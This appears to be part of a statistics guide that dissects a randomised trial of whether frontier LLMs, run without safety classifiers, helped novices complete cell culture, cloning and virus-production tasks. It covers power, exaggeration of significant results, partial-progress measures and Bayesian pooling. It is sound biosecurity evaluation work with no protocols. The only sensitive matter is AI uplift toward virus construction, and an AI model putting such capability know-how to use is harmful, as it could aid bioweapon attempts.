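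A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but other research suggested that any real difference would be well below one percentage point. Even if the real difference were one point, a significant result from a study of that size would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, and it would overstate the difference by a factor of eight on average.

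Rare successes reduce the power of uplift studies and make their significant results exaggerate the effect. If AI doubles a 5% success rate, a study with 100 people per arm has roughly 38% power, and its significant results overstate the gain by about 70% on average. With even fewer successes, the exaggeration can be larger. For example, nine successes in total across two equal arms must split at least eight to one to be significant under Fisher's test, so the smallest significant risk ratio is 8. If the true ratio were 2, any significant result would overstate it at least fourfold.

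Wrong signs are less of a concern with a one-sided test for benefit, because an AI that truly lowers the success rate will produce significant "uplift" in fewer than 5% of studies. But if many groups run small studies and only the significant ones attract attention, those errors will be overrepresented among the studies people read.

Not everyone finds these measures useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect of interest, as a non-inferiority test does in reverse. To address exaggeration, it recommends estimates adjusted for selection, or the *critical effect size*, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant in a given study. The eight-to-one split is an example of a critical effect size, and is probably a clearer warning than an average exaggeration ratio. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016),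 Gelman himself writes that he would not typically use the tools directly, because he does not want to summarise data by statistical significance.

### Calculating power after the study

When a study finds nothing significant, researchers often want to know whether it had enough power. One common approach is to calculate its power by assuming that the observed effect is the true effect. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) call using such calculations to interpret results "fundamentally flawed".

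The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains that the p-value completely determines post hoc power, so calculating it adds no information. For a one-sided test based on the bell curve, a p-value of 5% gives 50% power, a p-value of 20% gives 21%, and a p-value of 50% gives 5%. Every non-significant result therefore has post hoc power below 50%, regardless of sample size. Gelman and Carlin complain that researchers use the low figure to explain away results they didn't want.

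Observed power can also lead to backward conclusions. Higher observed power means a lower p-value, so if two studies both found nothing significant, the one with higher observed power has the stronger evidence for an effect. Someone might mistake it for the stronger evidence that there is no effect.

The objection does not apply to every power calculation that uses data from a finished study, and Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against applying it that broadly. Researchers can choose an effect size for reasons outside the study, such as a doubling that would worry policymakers, and calculate the power to detect it at the baseline rate they observed. Hong and colleagues did this for odds ratios of 2 and 3. The calculated power doesn't depend on how well the AI arm happened to do, so it describes what the study could have found.

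A study's power depends on the baseline rate, which the study may have measured poorly. If 5 out of 100 people in the internet-only arm succeed, the power to detect a doubling is about 38%. But the Wilson interval for that rate is 2.2% to 11.2%, and for baseline rates in that interval, power runs from about 22% to about 69%. The confidence interval for the effect is usually more informative than a power calculation for judging a completed study, because it uses the results from both arms. The power calculation is more useful for deciding how large the next study should be.

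## The largest laboratory trial: design, planned power and result

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have 90% power. Under their planning assumptions, about 45 of the 153 participants would have completed all three core tasks. Only nine did, four with AI assistance and five without. Some readers took this as good news about AI and bioweapons. How good the news is depends on which effects the trial could have detected.

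### Who took part and what they did

The researchers recruited adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates. Half of the participants came from the biological sciences and about a third from other STEM fields. The "novices" were therefore mostly science students with little bench experience, who would probably find the work easier than a random member of the public would.

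Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before the random draw, so both arms started with the same training. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The draw used random numbers published by NIST, the US standards agency, so that anyone could check afterwards for tampering.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks. Pipetting was a warm-up, and measuring RNA was an extra task released late in the trial. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (making a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own). Together they model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, and completing all three was the primary endpoint.

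People in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so participants faced fewer refusals than ordinary customers would.

Participants handed in their samples under coded names. Two couriers, who had no role in the scoring or analysis, collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms. The assessors and statisticians did not know who had used AI. Most of the pass marks were also based on instrument readings, such as cell counts and DNA sequences, which left little room for biased judgement.

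In exit surveys, four people in the internet-only arm admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have broken the rules without admitting it, but hiding a large effect would take a lot of unreported use.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Its members might welcome a null result. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and blind scoring of a pre-registered endpoint gave the funders little opportunity to influence the result.

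### How the researchers arrived at 75 people per arm

The researchers based their sample size on pilot simulations of the core tasks. They assumed success rates of 53% in the internet-only arm and 58% in the AI arm for cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% for cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production. The assumed benefit of AI was therefore mostly in cloning and virus production.

The assumed correlation of 0.40 was between cell culture and virus production, and the researchers treated cloning as independent of both. The formula for two correlated steps gives the share of the internet-only arm that succeeds at cell culture and virus production:

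0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.321

Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8%, exactly the rate in the paper. The same calculation for the AI arm is

0.58 × 0.63 + 0.40 × √(0.58 × 0.42 × 0.63 × 0.37) = 0.461

and multiplying by 0.855 gives 39.4%. The paper has 40.4%. The extra point may come from random variation in the simulations, or it may be a slip.

Whether the AI arm's rate is assumed to be 40.4% or 39.4% makes little difference to the required sample size. For 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the formula from the previous section gives 73 people per arm at the higher rate and 79 at the lower. A common variant, which pools the two arms' rates to calculate the significance threshold, gives 75 and 82. Hong and colleagues settled on about 75 per arm, aimed to enrol 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and got 153. Fisher's exact test, which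 they used in the end, would need about 84 per arm for 90% power, but the trial would still have had roughly 85% power if the planning values had been right.

### What happened

The table sets the planning values beside the results. (The published rates and ratios imply the counts for the single tasks.)

| | Planned, internet only | Planned, AI | Observed, internet only (of 76) | Observed, AI (of 77) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
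|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | n/a | n/a | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | n/a | n/a | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
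| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

For the primary endpoint, the risk difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

With nine successes in total, the result could be significant only if at least eight were in the AI arm. By chance alone, at least eight would fall in that arm 1.8% of the time, and at least seven would 8.6% of the time. A split of seven to two would therefore not have been significant, even though people with AI would have been more than three times as likely to finish.

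If the total were not fixed at nine and the internet-only arm still had five successes, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, compared with the 31 or so that the plan had anticipated.

In the internet-only arm, the planned success rate for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the actual rates for cloning and virus production were less than a third of the planned ones. The planners expected AI to raise the success rate by 27 percentage points in cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse, and by only 5 points in cell culture, where it did 13.6 points better.

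None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. It was one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues made no correction for testing several. If AI had no effect and the four outcomes were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 22% of the time. AI may well have helped with cell culture, but this result alone is weak evidence for it. (The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.)

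### The same few people succeeded

The overlap between tasks was especially strong in the internet-only arm. If success on the three tasks were independent, the expected rate of succeeding at all three would be 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118, or 1.2%. That is about one person out of 76, but five people succeeded at all three. Allowing for the fixed order of cell culture and virus production raises the expected number only to between one and two.

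The planners allowed for a correlation between cell culture and virus production but not for one involving cloning, which turned out to matter a great deal. Without the correlation involving cloning, probably even fewer people would have finished, only about four across both arms, and no split of four successes between the arms could have been statistically significant.

General ability may be part of the explanation. In the cell culture task, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of success, while prior biology experience made no detectable difference. Participants took the reasoning test at the end of the trial, so the comparison mostly covers people who stayed until then, and patience could matter as much as reasoning.

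### Which effects the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the observed baseline rate. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. With a baseline of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the AI arm.

These figures are probably too high. An exact calculation for Fisher's test, using the trial's sample size and a baseline of 5 in 76, gives about 24% and 59%. The original calculation may have used a less conservative method.

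Whether the trial was underpowered for the effect it was designed to detect depends on how we describe that effect. A rise from 18.8% to 40.4% is a gain of 21.6 percentage points, an odds ratio of 2.9 and a risk ratio of 2.15. At the planned baseline these are the same effect, but at the observed baseline they are very different:

| Planned effect, described as | Success rate in the AI arm, from a 6.6% baseline | Power with Fisher's test |
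|---|---|---|
| A gain of 21.6 points | 28.2% | about 97% |
| An odds ratio of 2.9 | 17.1% | about 56% |
| A risk ratio of 2.15 | 14.1% | about 35% |

The trial had plenty of power to detect the effect of an AI that helped an additional one in five novices finish, but it would probably have missed the effect of one that doubled a small chance of success.

The upper end of the confidence interval, 6.9 points, is far below the planned gain of 21.6 points, so the trial is good evidence against a benefit of that size under these conditions. But the interval includes a doubling of the baseline, which would add only 6.6 points. The interval for the risk ratio goes up to 2.62, so it also includes a doubling but excludes a tripling. A developer who had promised to rule out a gain of five points could not do so with this trial.

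The words "under these conditions" matter because the low baseline limits the gain in percentage points. With twice as much time, many more participants in both arms might finish, and an AI that multiplied the success rate by the same factor would add many more successes.

### How people read the null result

In the abstract, Hong and colleagues write that LLMs "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", and in the discussion they describe the trial as "underpowered to detect significant effects". Both statements can be true if a substantial increase means something like 20 percentage points, but the data don't support the first if it means a doubling. The abstract gives the two success rates and the p-value for the primary endpoint but no confidence interval, so someone who reads only the abstract can't tell which meaning the data support.

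Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, was more careful in its public summary. It wrote that the confidence intervals were wide and that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". It estimated the uplift for an average novice at between 0.69 and 2.4 times, based on a post-hoc model that combines results across tasks.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, called the result very informative because it surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Lowering them seems reasonable for anyone who shared the typical forecast of a rise from 12% to 27%, because the confidence interval excludes a gain of 15 points. Someone who expected AI to double a small chance of success has much less reason to change their mind.

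The AI arm's success rate is also somewhat reassuring on its own. Only 4 of 77 people succeeded with the best models of the time and no safety classifiers, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is about 2% to 13%. The trial gives a more precise estimate of how many AI-assisted beginners could do this work within eight weeks than of uplift.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) shortened the finding to "no significant uplift" from AI models. This is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the statistical meaning of "significant" could easily take it to mean that the models didn't help.

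Readers also disagree about whether the models or their users fell short. METR suggests that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment failed. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and the AI arm became less convinced that LLMs were helping between the second week and the last.

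If poor use of the models were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in cell culture (odds ratio for heavier use 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The interval is too wide to be conclusive, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, also blamed the models, telling the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

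### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a trial finds uplift among novices, people with some training may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers have often had training. Members with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

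The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. That could be true, because a novice's chance of carrying out a whole attack may be close to zero. But because there are so many novices, even a small rise in their chance of success could matter a lot.

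METR accepts that the trial directly addressed only one threat, and calls for researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now. These studies are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define. The trial's narrow scope is therefore a good reason to run other trials as well, but a trial of novices still has value.

A different worry is that beginners may learn the skills they lack. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The trial offers some support for their view. More than half of the internet-only arm succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, without a teacher or AI, although many people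 had thought this task depended heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually acquire by practice or from a teacher. The low success rates for cloning and virus production are evidence against their view, but those participants also had only eight weeks to learn.

### No repeat with newer models so far

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site has said it intends to repeat and refine the study, and METR proposes running a new trial about every six months.

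According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost, and expects later trials to be quicker now that researchers have learned how to run them.

The nearest thing to an update is a review of participants' transcripts by Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models had. In one example, an older model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a newer one got both right. Cloning was the core task where the AI arm had done worse, so better advice there could raise the number of people who complete all three core tasks. But comparing advice can't show how many novices would follow it successfully.

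A repeat of the trial at the same size could detect a large change. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clarify the policy implications. From a baseline of 6.6%, a trial with 153 people would have about 80% power to detect that gain with Fisher's test. It would also almost certainly detect a fivefold uplift, which forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But a new trial with the same endpoint and baseline would need at least 250 people in each arm to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate.

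## Measuring partial progress instead of completion

Of the 153 people in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 144 failed the primary endpoint, which required success at every step and so gave them all the same score. Some of them never started a core task, while 14 others, ten of them in the AI arm, succeeded at cell culture and virus production and failed only at cloning. The published counts imply the results for these 14, because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture.

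Researchers who can't recruit hundreds more people can try to learn more from each participant. Hong and colleagues used four finer measures: milestones, ordered steps, time to success, and a statistical model that combines results across tasks. The AI arm did somewhat better on most of them. How much that matters depends on whether people who get further would eventually finish.

### What a pass mark throws away

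Many pass marks reduce a measurement to pass or fail. In virus production, for example, the measurement was the amount of virus in each sample.

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston warned medical researchers against reducing continuous scores to two categories, comparing a split at the median to throwing away a third of the data. The figure assumes that scores follow a bell curve and the treatment shifts them slightly. A median split then keeps about 64% of the information about the shift, which is the most any single cutoff can keep. A pass mark that only 5% of people reach keeps about 22%, so a study using it would need more than four times as many people to detect the same shift as a study using the full scores.

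Some outcomes have a few ordered levels instead of a continuous score. For these, a formula by the statistician John Whitehead gives the approximate number of people needed in each arm:

n = 6(z_α + z_β)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp̄ᵢ³)]

Here OR is the odds ratio and p̄ᵢ is the share of people who end at level i, averaged over the two arms. When people are spread more evenly across the levels, the sum of cubes is smaller and the study needs fewer people.

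Take a hypothetical four-step task on which AI doubles the odds of reaching every step:

| Share of people who reach at least | Internet only | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80% | 88.9% |
| Step 2 | 50% | 66.7% |
| Step 3 | 25% | 40% |
| Step 4 (finished) | 10% | 18.2% |

With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a study that counts only finishers needs about 220 people per arm for 80% power. Counting everyone who reaches step 2 lowers that to about 105, and using the whole scale lowers it to about 81. Most of the reduction therefore comes from moving the pass mark from completion, which is rare, to an earlier step.

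### Milestones

A milestone is still scored pass or fail, but its threshold is lower than that for full success. Hong and colleagues pre-registered one for each task. In cloning, the milestone was one acceptable DNA construct, while full success required two perfect ones. The table compares the milestones with full success on the same tasks.

| | Milestone, internet only (of 76) | Milestone, AI (of 77) | Risk ratio for milestone (95% interval) | Risk ratio for success (95% interval) |
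|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 (64.5%) | 58 (75.3%) | 1.17 (0.95–1.46) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18 (23.7%) | 22 (28.6%) | 1.21 (0.71–2.06) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 10 (13.2%) | 10 (13.0%) | 0.99 (0.44–2.19) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7 (9.2%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.97 (0.87–4.55) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The AI arm reached the milestone more often in three of the four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.084, for RNA measurement.

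The milestones improved precision where success was rare. In cloning and RNA measurement, the intervals for the milestone are narrower, relative to the estimate, than those for success. In cell culture, the milestone gave weaker evidence than success did (p = 0.099 against 0.059). More than half of the participants succeeded in that task, so an easier endpoint added little information. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the milestones fairly late in each task. Most participants in the other three tasks missed them, so the milestones could not distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had made none.

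A milestone also works as a halfway point only if people must reach it to succeed, and in virus production they didn't have to. In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without it. The milestone depended on the share of cells that had taken up the supplied DNA and were glowing green, while success depended on the amount of virus. Someone could make enough virus to succeed with too few green cells to reach the milestone, especially after the researchers lowered the threshold for success.

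### Ordered steps

To capture earlier progress, Hong and colleagues split cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement into five to seven steps each. The first step was starting the task and the last was full success. In cloning, the intermediate steps included requesting materials, requesting the right ones and submitting a construct for sequencing. Each participant's score was the furthest step they reached. For virus production, the researchers replaced the milestone with a much lower threshold for glowing cells, which probably avoided most of the problem above.

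They analysed the scores with a *proportional-odds model*, fitted separately to each task. It has the form

log odds of reaching at least step k = αₖ + β × AI

where AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the others. Each step has its own αₖ, which is lower for harder steps. But there is only one β, so AI multiplies the odds of reaching every step by the same factor, e^β. The hypothetical table above follows this rule with a factor of 2.

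This assumption provides the extra power. Many people reach the early steps, so there is plenty of data on them, and the model applies the effect it estimates from that data to the last step too. If AI helps people start but not finish, the single odds ratio will still be above 1, because it is a kind of average over the steps. In that case it is a poor guide to whether AI helps people complete the task.

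For each task, Hong and colleagues report the posterior probability that the odds ratio is above 1, meaning the probability of any benefit given the statistical model, the prior and the data. These probabilities ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. With weak priors, they are usually close to one minus a one-sided p-value, so the strongest result is comparable to p = 0.04 and the weakest to p = 0.19. They also don't measure the size of the benefit, since a 2% increase in the odds would count as much as a doubling.

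A simpler summary of the same data sounds much more impressive. The AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's public summary gives 16 of 17, probably because it divided the tasks into fewer steps.) If the steps were independent coin tosses, the chance of 21 or more heads would be about 1 in 180,000.

But the steps are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through to the end. If the people in the AI arm happened to be more patient, that arm could lead at almost every step without any help from AI. Even if each of the four tasks were an independent coin toss, the AI arm would have a 1 in 16 chance of leading in all of them. The true chance is probably higher because the same people did all four tasks. The count of 21 out of 22 therefore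 adds very little to the results of the proportional-odds models.

A smaller worry is that participants reported for themselves when they had started a task, and they knew which arm they were in. This first step therefore lacked the blind scoring that the later laboratory results had.

### Time to success

A pass-or-fail endpoint also doesn't measure speed. A participant who succeeds in week two counts the same as one who succeeds on the last afternoon, although the first had time to do much more afterwards.

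Hong and colleagues compared the average time to success up to a cut-off near the end of the trial, a measure called the *restricted mean survival time*. They counted anyone who had not succeeded by then as having taken the whole period. In cell culture, where the cut-off was about 53 days, the average was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 in the internet-only arm. The difference of 6.0 days was statistically significant (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1, P = 0.02). Half of the AI arm had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 in the other arm. Participants in the AI arm also needed fewer attempts, a median of three instead of four.

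The average can fall because more people succeed, even if nobody is faster. Suppose two groups of ten have 50 days, and anyone who doesn't succeed is counted as 50 days. Five people in the first group and seven in the second succeed, all on day 30. The averages are 40 and 36 days, so the second group looks four days faster. The trial's six-day difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people with AI succeeded six days faster, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, interprets it that way.

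In cell culture, the AI arm seems to have had both more successes and faster ones. A rough reconstruction from the published success rates suggests that people who succeeded did so three or four days sooner on average in the AI arm. The rest of the six-day gap comes from the larger number who succeeded. The time result therefore overlaps with the 13.6-point difference in success rates, and we shouldn't count the two as separate pieces of evidence.

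The result was also one of five planned exploratory comparisons of time, covering four tasks and the core sequence. If the five were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Because participants worked on several tasks in parallel, Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of general efficiency rather than speed at a particular task. A participant who put cloning aside to concentrate on cell culture would finish cell culture sooner without being any better at it.

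Whether the pipetting result was significant depended on the statistical method. The median time to pass was about two days with AI and three without, and a *log-rank test*, which compares how quickly successes accumulate over the whole trial, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.016. The difference in average times was not significant (P = 0.36). People who never passed were counted as taking the full 53 days, which probably added so much variation that a gap of a day or two among the others was hard to detect.

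Measuring time to success added almost nothing for the primary endpoint, because this analysis needs successes just as a comparison of success rates does. The average was 51.9 days in the internet-only arm and 52.0 in the AI arm, out of 53, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 1.5 days. The interval was narrow only because nearly everyone in both arms counted as taking the full period. The five finishers in the internet-only arm lowered its average by about 1.1 days. Doubling their number would lower it by roughly another 1.1 days, a difference still inside the interval.

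The time analysis also assumes that people who left would otherwise have done about as well as those who stayed, because it counts them only up to the day they left. The main analysis counted them as failures. If people tend to leave because they are struggling, the time analysis makes both arms look better than they were.

### Combining the tasks in one model

Only nine people completed the core sequence, but participants passed 279 single tasks between them, counting pipetting and RNA measurement. The average was 1.95 tasks per person in the AI arm and 1.70 in the internet-only arm. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues built a Bayesian model that uses all of these results. In outline, it has the form

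log odds that person i passes task j = aⱼ + uᵢ + bⱼ × AIᵢ

Here aⱼ is how easy task j is, uᵢ is how capable person i is, and bⱼ is the effect of AI on task j. The model includes uᵢ because one very able participant might pass all five tasks. Without it, those five passes would be counted as if they came from five different people, and the results would look more certain than they are.

The researchers could have estimated each bⱼ separately, which would give five very uncertain answers. They could also have assumed that AI has the same effect on every task, which gives one more precise answer that may be wrong. *Partial pooling* is a compromise, in which the effects differ between tasks but scatter around a common average. Each task's estimate moves towards the average, and it moves further when the task has little data. A simplified version for one task, with risk ratios on a log scale,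 is

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the task's own estimate and τ is how much the true effects vary between tasks.

Cloning had an observed risk ratio of 0.85 and a standard error of about 0.35. If the average ratio is 1.2 and τ is 0.2, then w is about 0.25 and the pooled estimate for cloning is 1.10. The estimate has changed from harm to a small benefit without any new data on cloning. If τ is 1 instead, w is about 0.89 and the estimate is 0.88, close to the observed ratio.

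So a lot depends on τ, and five tasks are too few to estimate it well. The *prior*, which describes the values the researchers consider plausible before seeing the data, then has more influence than it would with fifty tasks. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative, meaning that they only slightly downweight extreme values. This is a sensible choice, but a prior that is weak for most purposes can still affect an estimate of how much five effects vary.

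### How a ratio of 0.79 becomes 1.32

For the core sequence, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, with four finishers against five. The model's estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The model's estimate reverses the direction of the observed effect, which looks suspicious.

This is mostly because of how the successes overlapped. The model estimates each person's chance of success on each task, then calculates how often people would pass all three. The observed ratios for the three core tasks were 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, which multiply to about 1.6, so if success on the tasks had been independent, people with AI would have been expected to complete all three more often. But five of the nine people who produced virus in the internet-only arm also succeeded at cloning, compared with four of the 14 in the AI arm.

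The model uses the same distribution of skill for both arms, so it attributes most of that contrast to chance. Its estimate is lower than 1.6, probably because able people tend to pass every task with or without AI, so the gains on single tasks don't multiply fully.

Luck is a reasonable explanation when the numbers are this small. With one more finisher in the AI arm and one fewer in the internet-only arm, the observed ratio would have been 1.23. But the transcripts contain plenty of bad AI advice on cloning, which may have held back people who could otherwise have finished. If so, part of the contrast is real and 1.32 is too high.

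The researchers scored four versions of the model on how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, with higher scores being better. Adding a term for each person's skill raised the score from about −363 to −309, a large improvement. Partial pooling raised it by only about two points, which is small compared with the uncertainty of about 16 in each score. The data therefore strongly support the idea that some people are better at everything, but provide little evidence about whether AI has similar effects on different tasks. All four versions gave broadly similar overall estimates, which is somewhat reassuring, though they disagreed about individual tasks.

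Hong and colleagues also used the model to predict the effect of AI on a "typical" task that was not in the trial, and got a risk ratio of 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This prediction treats the five tasks as a fair sample of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers chose them partly for safety and convenience, and one was a warm-up that about 80% of people passed. The upper limit of 2.62 coincidentally matches the upper confidence limit for the primary endpoint, which applies to the whole sequence of tasks rather than a single task. If AI made success on each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely.

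The same estimate measures how often people pass a whole task, but *From Protocol to Pipette* describes it as a 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement". A separate analysis of the steps produced odds ratios.

### Does progress predict completion?

The main argument for these measures is that the deadline was artificial. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. Some of the ten people in the AI arm who lacked only cloning might have finished with more time, or with the better advice that newer models give.

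Partial progress can also show where people get stuck. In the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, nine participants passed the first day's work on their first attempt. On the second day, one of the four remaining people in the internet-only arm passed, compared with three of five in the AI arm. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. Counting only finishers would have hidden that nearly all the failures came on the second day. The pilot's report recommends recording several well-defined measures along the protocol and gives up on formal hypothesis tests, because people vary too much and studies are too small. Giving up on tests goes too far, since a study with no test or interval leaves readers to guess how much of a difference is luck.

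Active Site also argues that success rates for single tasks and their steps are closer to 50%, which makes differences easier to detect statistically. This is true of cell culture and many early steps, but not of full success in cloning, virus production or RNA measurement, where fewer than one in five succeeded in either arm. Active Site concedes that single tasks are "less direct proxies for end-to-end success".

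The dispute is mainly about whether progress caused by AI leads to completion. People who make more progress are more likely to finish, but that doesn't settle the question, because careful and able people do both. If an AI gave every beginner a convincing shopping list on the first day, more people would get past the early steps. But if these additional people lacked the skill for the later steps, they would fail there instead, and the number of finishers would stay the same.

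*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about a version of this problem, in which the outcomes cover only the part of the work that the model makes easier. The early steps of a laboratory task are mostly reading, planning and choosing materials, where we would expect a chatbot to help most. The cloning data fit this concern because the AI arm requested materials sooner but got them right about equally often. The ordered scale credits any request, right or wrong, so a quick wrong answer from a chatbot can count as progress.

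We can also check whether the AI arm's lead at the milestone lasted to the end of each task. In cell culture, the lead grew from nine people to eleven. In RNA measurement, it shrank from seven to three. In cloning, a lead of four became a deficit of two, and in virus production, a tie became a lead of five. The milestone and the final result favored the same arm in only two of the four tasks. Except in cell culture, the numbers are so small that the mismatches could easily be due to chance, so this trial can neither validate the milestones nor rule them out as useless.

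Validating partial progress as a substitute for completion would take several trials that measure both, so researchers could check whether trials with larger gains in progress also have larger gains in completion. According to the Hindustan Times, Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but two trials would be very few for this comparison.

Until then, the finer measures make it fairly likely that mid-2025 models gave beginners some help, especially with getting started and with cell culture. They are weak evidence that more beginners would have finished with more time. A future trial that found no gain at any step would be considerably more reassuring than one with four finishers in one group and five in the other, because far more people would have contributed to the result.

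## What pre-registration fixes, and what it cannot fix

The trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign of a benefit from AI on its primary endpoint, but found signs of one on most of the finer measures. Someone free to choose between these measures after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion. Pre-registration removes much of this freedom because it fixes the main test before anyone knows the results.

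### Picking the best of several endpoints

Suppose AI has no effect, and a study tests five independent endpoints at the 5% level. The chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A researcher who reports only the best of the five therefore claims a false-positive rate of 5% when the actual rate is 22.6%.

Endpoints in the same study usually overlap, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If each pair of test results has a correlation of 0.5, the rate is about 17%.

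Picking the endpoint with the largest estimate also distorts the confidence interval. With five independent endpoints and no effect, that estimate is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, and its 95% interval contains the true value only 88% of the time. If researchers commit to one endpoint in advance, they report it whether it looks good or bad, so the false positive rate stays at 5% and the interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

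But this commitment doesn't increase power. At the baseline rate that Hong's team observed, Fisher's test had only about a 35% chance of detecting the planned risk ratio of 2.15. Registration also doesn't prevent the exaggeration that comes with low power. With five successes in the internet-only arm, the risk ratio had to be about 2.6 or more to be significant. If AI truly doubled the success rate, any significant result would have overstated the effect.

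*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier online retail study that reported a 55% increase in click-through rate from rounding the corners of square buttons. Tests with much higher power suggested little or no effect.

### Deciding exactly what to estimate

Naming an endpoint still leaves choices open. If someone in the AI arm gives up in week two, researchers could count that person as a failure, leave them out, or estimate what they would have done if they had stayed, and each option measures a different effect.

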